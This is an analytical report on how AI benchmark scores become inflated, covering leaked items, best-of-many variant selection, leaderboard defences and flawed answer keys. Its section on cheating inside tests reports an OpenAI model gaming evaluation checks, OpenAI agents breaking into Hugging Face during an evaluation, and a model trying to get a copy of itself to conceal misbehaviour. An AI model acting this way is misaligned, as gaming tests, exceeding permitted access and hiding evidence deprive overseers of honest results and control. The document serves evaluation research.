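A gap between a model's scores on public and hidden tests may come from memorisation, a difference in difficulty, a different kind of task or chance. The case for memorisation is stronger if similar models have no gap, and stronger still if the gap is larger for models with more exposure to the test. Djiré and colleagues found an example by altering inputs instead of hiding tests. StarCoder, a coding model whose training data included material from the programming benchmark APPS, was very sensitive to small changes in some APPS problems. Its sensitivity scores reached 0.8, while Qwen2.5-Coder's stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks.

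Reddy and Karmakar claim a similar link for MMLU, saying that rewording the questions hurt scores most in the most contaminated subjects. Their figures don't fit this well. Their web search flagged 18.1% of science and mathematics questions, the highest share of any category, but mathematics scores fell by only 5.1 points. Law scores fell by 19.8 points, although the search flagged only 12.7% of questions in the professional subjects, which include law.

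The absence of a gap is harder to interpret. The private items may have leaked, the test may be too small, or both scores may be too close to 100% for a gap to appear. A strong model may also have memorised the public items but be able to solve new ones anyway, as Zhang and colleagues suspect of the leading models on GSM8K. Training on similar tasks can also raise both scores. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, the model trained on close copies of one half of the items, yet comparing its scores on the two halves afterwards would have revealed almost nothing.

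Someone who only wants to know how well a model performs can often ignore the gap between its public and hidden scores. If the hidden items are a fair sample of the relevant tasks, the hidden score already excludes any gain from memorising the public items. The gap matters more for models that have been run only on the public test. GSM1k's results suggest that a GSM8K score was a fair guide for the leading models of 2024 but could be up to 8 points too high for others.

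## Leaked items, repeated attempts and cheating during the test

A hidden test rules out memorised answers only while its questions stay hidden, and its score measures ability only if the model solved the questions. Both conditions can fail even when no developer trains a model on similar tasks. Testing itself can leak questions, scores can reveal information about questions that stay secret, and a model can cheat during the test.

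### From query logs to training data

When a tester sends questions to a commercial model, the developer may log them and the model's replies, for example to find faults or detect misuse. Staff may later choose logged conversations as training data, or have a model write new tasks based on them. The test questions would then reach the next model even though nobody published them or tried to steal them.

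The log may include correct answers, even though it doesn't include the answer key. This is a particular problem for ARC-AGI-3. The tester sends back a new screen after every move, so the log of a winning run is a complete solution to the game.

A small leak is hard to notice. Suppose five of the 55 semi-private games leak, and a model that would otherwise score 60% gets full marks on them. Its overall score rises to 63.6%, well within the margin of error for 55 games.

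The main remedy is a contract under which the company keeps no copy of the questions after its model has replied. *ARC Prize Verified*, the ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy, requires this agreement, known as zero data retention, from every company whose model the foundation tests. The agreement makes deliberate reuse a breach of contract and leaves less time for accidents. But it doesn't remove copies kept from earlier tests, and outsiders can't easily check that a company deleted everything.

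Insisting on zero retention can also leave a leading model untested. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days for safety work, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A commenter in the forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quotes the company's pledge not to train new models on this data. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that ARC Prize still declined to run its verified tests on one of these models, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after the launch, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. By then, OpenAI had announced a way to monitor safety without keeping customers' prompts.

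ARC Prize also replaces its tests about once a year, which limits how long a leak can affect scores. Each new test takes work to build, and its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Between replacements, ARC Prize watches the gap between public and semi-private scores, since a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked.

For ARC-AGI-3, it is unclear how much scores on the public and semi-private games should differ. The testing policy describes the public games as harder, which contradicts the ARC Prize Foundation's paper. GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score on the public games fits the paper better. When outside developers submit a system for verification, the policy allows a difference of up to 15 points between the two sets, and the effect of five leaked games would easily fall within that margin.

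### Answers on the web

A model that can search the web during a test may find the answers there. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in research agents, programs in which a language model searches, reads pages and decides what to look up next. It uses six public medical benchmarks and distinguishes three kinds of leak. The mildest is a search result that points to a benchmark's files or to an exam website. A more serious leak is a page with the question's wording or its source passage, and the worst is a page with both the question and the answer. In one run, Alibaba's agent Tongyi DeepResearch found an answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, then abandoned its own reasoning and copied it.

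The same agent found the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions from MedMCQA, a set based on medical entrance exams. It would have answered most of them correctly anyway, so the leaks could have changed its result on only a minority. In the larger group of questions with leaked answers, it got 97.5% right, compared with 84.4% when its searches turned up only the mildest kind of leak. If leaked answers caused that whole difference, they added about three points to its overall score.

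Wang and colleagues' highest estimate of the inflation is 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. This appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all the questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which they detected no leak (20.8%). The evidence is weak because the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which can add at most two percentage points, and the difference between the questions with and without leaks could be due to chance.

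Keeping the questions private ensures that nobody has posted the answers in advance, but an agent with web search may leak a question by typing part of it into a search engine. ARC Prize keeps web search switched off for this reason. The drawback is that the tested system differs from the one people use. Web search raised Tongyi DeepResearch's score on MedMCQA from 72.5% to 87.3%, and if the three-point estimate is roughly right, most of that gain was legitimate.

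A tester who wants to measure research ability can give the agent a fixed copy of the web with the benchmark pages removed, though someone has to build the copy and keep it up to date. The tester can also read the agent's search history, but this takes time and not every company provides a full record. Wang and colleagues used a second language model to do the reading, and on one benchmark it caught 83% of the leaked answers that people had identified.

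### The best of 25 variants

Suppose a developer makes 25 variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and tests them all on the same 100 hidden items. Each score has a standard error of five points. The highest of 25 independent results is on average 1.97 standard errors above the mean, so the best variant will score about 60%. A developer who publishes only that score gains ten points by luck, because the same variant would average 50% on new items.

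The gain shrinks with more items, to about three points for 1,000. It also shrinks if the errors in the variants' scores are correlated, and versions of one model tend to fail on the same items. A correlation of ρ multiplies the gain by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from ten points to about seven. If all the variants fail on exactly the same items, there is no gain.

The tester can remove the bias by retesting the top-scoring variant on items that none of the variants has been tested on, but this requires a second hidden set. Publishing all 25 scores is easier, and readers would see that 60% was the top of a range centred on 50%. ARC Prize tries to prevent the problem by telling companies not to use its tests as a development tool, but this deprives developers of feedback they could use to improve their models.

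### Limiting what scores reveal

Combining many attempts exploits scores more effectively than picking the best one. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how to do this. Suppose an entrant in a competition with 100 yes-or-no questions submits 100 sheets of random answers and sees the score of each. The best sheet will get about 62 right. The entrant can do better by keeping every sheet that scored at least 50 and taking the majority answer to each question. On average, these sheets contain slightly more right answers than wrong ones, and the majority vote combines their small advantages. The combined sheet would score about 70%, although the entrant has never read a question, but it would still score only about 50% on new questions.

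With k attempts at a test of n questions, this attack inflates the score in proportion to √(k/n). Picking the best of k attempts inflates it only in proportion to √(log(k)/n), so limits on the number of attempts matter most when entrants can learn from each score.

In *The reusable holdout* (2015), the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to answer many queries while revealing little about the hidden data. The tester has a training set, which the developer can see, and a hidden set from the same source. For each query, the procedure is:

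1. Calculate the model's score on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added to the threshold, report the training score.
3. If they differ by more, report the hidden score with a little noise, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering until there is a new hidden set.

Suppose the threshold is four points. If a model scores 72% on the training set and 70% on the hidden set, the developer sees "72%" and learns only that the hidden score is close to that. If a model scores 85% and 73%, the developer might see "74%" and can tell that the training score is too high.

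This protection makes the scores the developer sees less exact, and the tester must eventually replace the hidden set. The method suits tests whose visible and hidden items are alike. In ARC-AGI-3, however, the hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones, so scores on the two sets could differ by more than the threshold for most models, and the budget would run out quickly.

The Ladder is simpler and made for leaderboards, which need to show only each entrant's best score. The tester publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise the old score stays. The table shows an example with a step of two points.

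| Submission | Score on the hidden items | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60% |
| 2 | 61.4% | 60% |
| 3 | 62.9% | 62% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 62% |

The entrant can't tell whether the second submission was slightly better than the first or much worse. The published score can also rise at most 50 times between 0% and 100%, however many submissions the entrant makes, so an attacker learns little of use from it.

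Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the error in the published best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). They also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k/n), even if entrants choose all their submissions in advance. The Ladder therefore doesn't make small tests reliable. With 25 equally good variants and 100 items, luck alone adds ten points, and a step large enough to hide that gain would also hide most real improvements.

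Choosing the step is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets it automatically by testing whether the new submission is significantly better than the old one. This version stayed accurate under a version of the majority-vote attack. When they applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on judging photographs, the ranking hardly changed. Kaggle's own scores had shown little overfitting, so this result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm when nobody is attacking.

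Blum and Hardt also suggest that overfitting is often mild in practice because entrants who look only at whether a new submission clearly beats their last one are in effect following the Ladder themselves. This fits the close agreement between public and hidden scores in the 120 Kaggle competitions described earlier.

A drawback of the Ladder is that entrants get no feedback on small improvements. Its simplest version also assumes that each entrant has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed for the Ladder's guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so the tester would have to write about ten times as many items if an entrant had ten accounts.

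### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by users' votes. A user enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. The Bradley–Terry statistical model turns these votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. The constant supply of new prompts makes memorised answers less useful, but developers can still publish only their best result.

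*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies had this option. The team identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and ten from Google. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of the variants they rejected. To measure the effect of luck, the team submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

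The study's simulations are less convincing. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but another reports about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and says this fades as new votes arrive. It also points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, and that any developer may test several variants.

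The operators are right about the simulation, because its spread includes real differences in quality and a better variant should get a higher rating. But overlapping intervals don't rebut the main criticism, because picking the highest-rated variant benefits from this kind of noise. The two copies had margins of roughly 21 points either way. With such margins, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 21 points on average, equivalent to a 53% win rate against an equal opponent. That is a small advantage for a user choosing a model, but it can move a model several places up a crowded leaderboard.

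New votes can correct the rating after release if they are for the same model, but Singh and colleagues say nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Most of the researchers behind the study work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every variant's score permanently and limiting each company to, for example, three variants at a time. Companies would then have to reveal how their unfinished models performed, and might test fewer of them. LMArena proposed a milder rule. If a company tests more than ten variants in parallel, the published score would be provisional until the released model has 2,000 new votes. This deals with the bias directly, but the ranking would take longer to settle. The rule would not stop companies from collecting users'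 prompts through private testing and training on them.

### Cheating inside the test

Even if a scorer is kept secret from developers, an AI agent that can run programs may look for its hidden checks or the expected answer instead of doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found so much of this behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not produce a reliable result.

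METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts exploiting faults in the test environment and using methods that the task forbids as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

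| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The way a tester scores cheating can change a model's success rate. In an invented example, a model solves two of ten long tasks honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 50% if the tester excludes those attempts.

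Counting cheating as failure is sensible for a certificate, because the model did not do the task as required. It may underestimate what the model can do, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated would have left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

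In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, which is further evidence that a test's scorer needs protection. Testers can keep the scorer and the answers on a separate machine and block connections that the task doesn't need. This takes engineering work, and a tightly closed environment is less like the settings where people use agents. Testers also need to read records of the runs, which is slow and won't catch everything. Deciding before the test how to score cheating takes almost no effort and prevents anyone from choosing the most flattering figure afterwards.

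If evaluators detect less cheating in a later model, it may be more honest, or it may have learned to hide its cheating. METR raises this possibility about misconduct in general, and says that checking it would require deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

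## Training on tasks that resemble the hidden ones

A developer that knows what the hidden tasks look like can beat the test by training a model on a great many tasks of the same kind, without any cheating during the run. Agreements to delete the test questions and limits on the number of attempts do not prevent this, because the developer needs neither leaked questions nor repeated attempts.

### Practice puzzles by the million

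The ARC Prize Foundation describes how this could work for the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2:

1. A model invents new puzzles in the published format.
2. It tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers and discards the failed attempts.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
5. The improved model goes back to the first step.

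The loop depends on a reliable check, which is easy to build for grid puzzles. If the model writes each puzzle's rule as a short program, running the program gives the right answer, and checking an attempt means comparing two grids cell by cell. Nobody has to look at the puzzles, so the loop can produce millions of them. It would work much worse for legal drafting, where no program can reliably tell a good contract from a bad one.

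If one puzzle's rule is that coloured cells fall to the bottom of their columns, the loop would soon produce variants in which cells fall to the left edge, stop at a grey wall or change colour when they land. A model that has practised all of these hardly needs to infer the rule of a hidden puzzle about falling cells, because it can pick the practised rule that fits.

A rough calculation shows how quickly practice can cover a family of tasks. Suppose every rule is a sequence of basic operations from a list of 50, such as "rotate" or "fill the gaps", and the developer generates a million random puzzles for each sequence length.

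| Operations in the rule | Possible rules | Practice puzzles per rule, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 400 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 8 |
| 4 | 6,250,000 | 0.16 |

A million training puzzles built from a list of 50 operations would cover every two-step rule, so a hidden two-step puzzle would be new only in its shapes and colours. The same number would cover only about 15% of four-step rules, which may be part of why ARC-AGI-2, with its longer rules, resisted this kind of training better than ARC-AGI-1. A rule that used an operation missing from the list would be new however many steps it had. The model might also learn the 50 operations separately and combine them in ways it had never practised. That skill would be more valuable, but we couldn't tell from a score on two-step puzzles whether the model had it or had just practised every combination.

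Developers can also target a benchmark without generating any tasks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes ranking documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and training on roughly the top tenth of the text. Even a few examples of a task in the training data may raise a model's score. *Task Contamination* (2023) found 33 examples of one language task, RTE, in the training data of Vicuna, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA. Vicuna beat LLaMA on that task by 10.6%, while Alpaca, a similar model with no such examples, beat LLaMA by 3.1%. Vicuna's and Alpaca's training data differed in other ways too, so the 33 examples may not explain the whole difference.

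### Gemini 3, o3 and NVARC

The foundation's main evidence that something like this happened to its first two tests comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's files store each cell as a number from 0 to 9, which people see as a colour, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6. In the official test, Gemini received only numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but its reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Picking two different colours at random from ARC's ten would match both numbers only 1 time in 90.

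Gemini was almost certainly trained on ARC material, but ARC's puzzles have been public since 2019, so Google could have picked up the colour code by accident while collecting web pages. Knowing the code is also very different from training on millions of generated puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges that its organisers can't tell whether the exposure was intentional or how much it raised scores. A tester could learn more by shuffling the numbers, which leaves the logic of most puzzles intact. A drop in the score would show that the model had relied on the familiar code, but a model whose training also included shuffled colours would pass this check.

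According to ARC Prize, OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the version of o3 tested in December 2024 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. ARC Prize publishes that set for systems to learn from, so this broke no rule, and o3's 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles was real success on new items. It is unclear how much the 300 puzzles contributed, because ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without them and OpenAI gave no further details. The result was also useful only briefly, because OpenAI confirmed when it released o3 in April 2025 that this was not the version ARC Prize had tested.

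The clearest example of targeted training is NVARC, the system two NVIDIA researchers used to win the 2025 competition. The competition's time limits ruled out long reasoning during the test, so the team did the hard reasoning beforehand. According to NVIDIA, they used open models to build a large, varied collection of ARC-style puzzles and trained much smaller models on it. The smaller models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns" when given the hidden puzzles.

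NVARC also used test-time training, in which the model is trained a little further on each hidden puzzle's own examples. If a puzzle has three example pairs, a system can hide one and train the model to predict it from the other two, using rotated and recoloured copies as extra training data. It then attempts the real question. The model learns during the test from information that every solver receives, so this is much closer to what Chollet wants to measure than the training done beforehand.

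NVARC solved 24% of the private puzzles, and the runner-up solved 16.5%. NVARC's win shows that targeted training can determine who wins a competition whose test items are all secret. But it failed on three-quarters of the puzzles, so such training, within the competition's computing limits, was far from enough to master ARC-AGI-2.

NVARC's score doesn't separate the effect of the practice puzzles from that of test-time training. Two smaller systems give a rough idea. CompressARC has no training before the test and learns each puzzle only from that puzzle's examples. It solves 4% of ARC-AGI-2. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports about 10% on the public evaluation set for a small network trained on 1,280 public puzzles. The scores rise with the amount of practice, as one would expect if practice matters a great deal, but NVARC's main model has four billion parameters,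 far more than the other two, so size may also explain some of its lead.

### Reworded problems in ordinary training data

Outsiders can search the training data of Olmo 3, unlike that of Gemini or o3. Spiesberger and colleagues searched it for semantic duplicates (reworded versions) of test items, covering all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the data from the first. They found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and of 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of contest problems.

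This could have happened without anyone targeting the benchmarks. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Programmers often write such functions, so a large collection of code will contain many of them even if the people who assembled it didn't know about MBPP.

The team also tested how such duplicates affect scores. They estimated that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. They then trained three models, each on 10,000 examples that included four reworded versions of every problem in one half of MuSR, the benchmark of story problems described earlier. On the other half, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data.

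The experiment is less realistic than it sounds, because the rate came from MBPP and the team found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's own data. Olmo's lead also appeared only late in training, when the clean version's accuracy on the unseen half had fallen from 57.4% to 51.0%. The results for the two Qwen models are stronger, because their clean versions improved but still fell well behind.

Training on one benchmark sometimes improved performance on another. Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on reworded problems from MBPP, a similar set, but did not rise after training on exact copies. Training on reworded MuSR problems left Olmo 3's accuracy on the related benchmark flat and raised Qwen3's only modestly. Evaluators therefore have to measure how far practice carries over for each pair of task families.

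### Practice as cheating and practice as learning

The ARC Prize Foundation calls training on lookalike games "domain-specific overfitting" and tries to keep its effects off the official leaderboard, because it wants to compare models with people who arrive at the testing centre knowing nothing about the games. A model that has practised on a million similar games does not start from the same point. Similarly, *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) notes that psychologists who test animals have to consider an animal's previous training and familiarity with the experimental setup before interpreting a success.

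Others see nothing wrong with such practice. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) doesn't count training on other material from the same domain as contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, say that using knowledge of a test's tasks in training is "not a malpractice". Similarly, a student who passes an algebra exam after solving 200 practice problems has learned algebra. Some developers go further and aim to include every common task in the training data. If they succeeded, users might seldom notice whether a model could handle unfamiliar tasks.

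Even if practice is legitimate, it can make comparisons between models misleading. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test. They fitted the formula

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the amount of computing used in training, c is the point at which models begin to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same computing. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The team then trained every model on the same practice material, and the lead shrank to half a point on both tests.

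"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" concludes that newer models did better mainly because they had more practice at the tasks. This is convincing for MMLU, which is a multiple-choice test. On two other benchmarks, the newer models had no clear lead when the tester scored each possible answer separately, but a large one when the same questions appeared as multiple choice. Memorised answers would have helped in either format, so the newer models had probably become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

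The 19-point difference on GSM8K may also reflect a real difference in mathematical skill. The practice material consisted of about 600,000 mathematics examples, which amounts to a course in school mathematics. Older models may have caught up because they learned the subject, and the newer ones may have led because they already knew it. If so, it would be wrong to adjust the difference away when choosing a model to do arithmetic.

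Which side is right depends on what the score is used for, as in the earlier example of the insurer. Suppose targeted training raises a model's score on hidden grid puzzles from 40% to 85%. The 85% is good evidence that the model solves puzzles of this family, but the extra 45 points don't support the claim that it copes with unfamiliar kinds of task until someone has tested it on other kinds.

The comparison with human examinations settles only the first of these claims. Settling the second would take long experience, which driving examiners have with people but nobody has with models that practise on a million generated problems. Developers can still train models on games like ARC Prize's hidden ones, even if the hidden games themselves "can't be memorized", as ARC Prize writes.

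### Keeping a family unfamiliar

One remedy is to make the hidden tasks unlike the published ones, as in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize tried this on a small scale in 2025, with three public games and three hidden ones. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the winning entry scored 12.58%. The entry learned which moves were likely to change the screen and tried those, using about 256,000 moves. Practice on the public games can't have taught it the rules of the hidden ones, but it still completed 18 levels by trial and error. ARC Prize concluded that some of its games were too easy to win by random search.

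Hidden families that differ from the published ones also make a score harder to interpret. If the public games are not typical of the hidden ones, outsiders can't tell which family the score describes, and a certificate must specify that family. Using different hidden families is not a lasting remedy either, because every ARC-AGI-3 game uses the same screen and a handful of controls. A developer could generate thousands of varied games in that format and hope to cover the hidden mechanics.

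A tester can limit such preparation by using each family once and then retiring it. All the models in a round would have to take the test at about the same time, before anyone could practise for it, and scores from different rounds would not be directly comparable. Having to create new families for each round also pushes testers towards small tests. If a round has 20 families and a model passes or fails each one as a whole, the margin of error for a score near 50% is about 22 points.

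A less expensive option is for developers to disclose how much of a test appears in their training data, as *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) proposes. Some researchers already check for this overlap. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical wording, near copies and shared meaning. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), which audits about six million examples, separates leaked questions from training on related tasks. Because checks for leaked questions look for matches with individual test items, a million lookalike puzzles could pass if none matched a hidden one. Developers would therefore also have to disclose whether they generated or selected data to resemble a benchmark.

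Disclosure can also penalise the most open developers. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's training data. Olmo's developers have since corrected the error. Outsiders could find the overlap only because the data was public, and a company with the same problem but closed data would have kept its score and reputation.

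### Measuring how far the gain carries over

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest giving every model the same practice before a test, so that earlier practice gives no advantage. This makes comparisons fairer, but testers can seldom retrain commercial models, and a retrained model differs from the one on sale. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that different training sets can give the same model very different scores, and proposes a version of the method that needs no separate training set. Equal practice would also defeat the purpose of ARC-AGI, which is meant to measure how systems handle tasks they have not practised.

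To test a claim about unfamiliar tasks, it is better to compare a model's gain on the benchmark with its gains on other kinds of reasoning task. Suppose a new version of a model improves from 40% to 80% on hidden puzzles, but only from 50% to 52% on the other tasks. Most of the improvement is then probably specific to the puzzles. If the score on the other tasks rises to 70% instead, the model has probably become better at reasoning in general.

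Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related control benchmark alongside each main one, on which the model scores well above chance. The score must also be low enough for an improvement to show. The developer should not have expected the control, because it could otherwise train for that too. Since successive versions of a commercial model usually differ in many ways, only the developer can compare two versions that differ only in the targeted training.

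Single successes on other tasks are weaker evidence. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's knowledge cut-off. The model can't have memorised that challenge, but it may have learned much from text about the first *Slay the Spire*. One win is also too few to estimate a success rate. To learn whether the ability carries over, a tester would need to choose several unrelated games before seeing any results, then have the model attempt them many times.

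## Who holds a hidden test and who can check it

A hidden test can also mislead if its answer key is wrong, and secrecy makes such mistakes harder to find. If 1,000 people use a public test and each has a 1% chance of noticing a particular mistake, somebody almost certainly will. If only five people ever see a hidden test, and each has a 20% chance of noticing the mistake, there is still a one-in-three chance that nobody does. Those five also choose the tasks and scoring rules, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether they favoured one company's models.

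### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote several hundred original problems for it, which typically take a specialist hours to solve. OpenAI paid for the work, but Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing this without permission. It received permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. Epoch then named OpenAI as a partner but did not explain what OpenAI had received in return, and many of the mathematicians did not know.

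Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the solutions to all but 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed written permission to show the problems to anyone else. In the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

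Access can help even a company that keeps such a promise. Unlike staff at rival companies, its staff can use the solutions to study why a model fails and adjust its training or harness, and to tell a model's mistake from a mistake in the answer key.

The 50 problems were supposed to provide an independent check, but *bruce's Shortform* points out that they weren't ready when Epoch first mentioned them as a safeguard. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately but said that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on those problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Even a completed check would catch only large distortions. If a model scores about 25%, a difference of up to 13 points between the 50 problems and the other 250 could be due to chance.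 The headline scores on Epoch's results page also combine all the private problems, so readers can't see how OpenAI's models do on the 50 alone.

Epoch's independence was still useful. OpenAI's announcement of a smaller model, o3-mini, included one score of 10% or less and another of at least 25%. Epoch ran the model itself and got 11%. Glazer suggested that the higher score might have come from much more computing power, extra tools or a majority vote over many attempts, and was fairly sure the public could not get that performance from the model.

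The errors took longer to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version of 12 June repaired 135 problems and dropped another 12, together 42% of the original 350. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted all the problems. Epoch had published only 12 of the problems, too few for outsiders to measure the error rate. If outsiders had found mistakes in five of those published problems, the true rate could have been anywhere from 19% to 68%.

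All models' scores rose after the correction, but their ranking stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts. The faulty version therefore ranked models reasonably well, but it would have been a poor basis for certifying them against a pass mark. In Tier 4, the hardest group, 19 of 50 problems had errors. In the worst case, where every error caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%.

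A tester can use AI reviewers to check every problem without showing it to more people, which eases the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny. But if the reviewer is a commercial model, the problems pass through its developer's servers, with the risk of leaks described earlier.

### Two audits of coding tests

Outsiders have found errors much faster in public tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a description of a fault in a real program and has to write a fix, which automated tests then check. OpenAI created this set of 500 tasks in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

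For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In one task, the automated tests look for a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The 82 flawed tasks mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed.

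Flaws like this also reward memorisation, since a model trained on the original fix can supply the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included memorised information from the software's release notes, which mention a parameter that the tests required but the description left out.

OpenAI recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro instead. One day later, the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks from it. Many tests barely checked the feature the task asked for. One test required a wrong answer copied from a buggy version of the program. It expected the program to answer "false" when asked whether 3 was absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4. A commenter who had audited all the public tasks judged 15% to 24% of them unsolvable.

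OpenAI then did its own audit and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true number may be higher.

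By then the best model had solved 587 of the 731 public tasks (80.3%). If 200 were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes, and the model may have guessed or remembered what other broken tasks required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

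OpenAI has an interest in which of these tests people use, because its own models take them. But anyone who doubts its findings can download the tasks and check them. Outsiders can't check the 276 commercial tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which its makers collected in a similar way. If these are broken at the same rate, there are about 80 broken tasks among them, which could explain part of the low scores on commercial tasks described earlier.

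### When the owner sells a competing product

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, owns FrontierCode, one of the private tests in the Artificial Analysis index. Version 2.0 has 132 tasks from open-source projects.

A company in the field can know what good code looks like and has a reason to pay for a serious test. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for the benchmark's first version from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. At that rate, 132 tasks would take more than 5,000 hours of work, which few neutral organisations could afford to fund.

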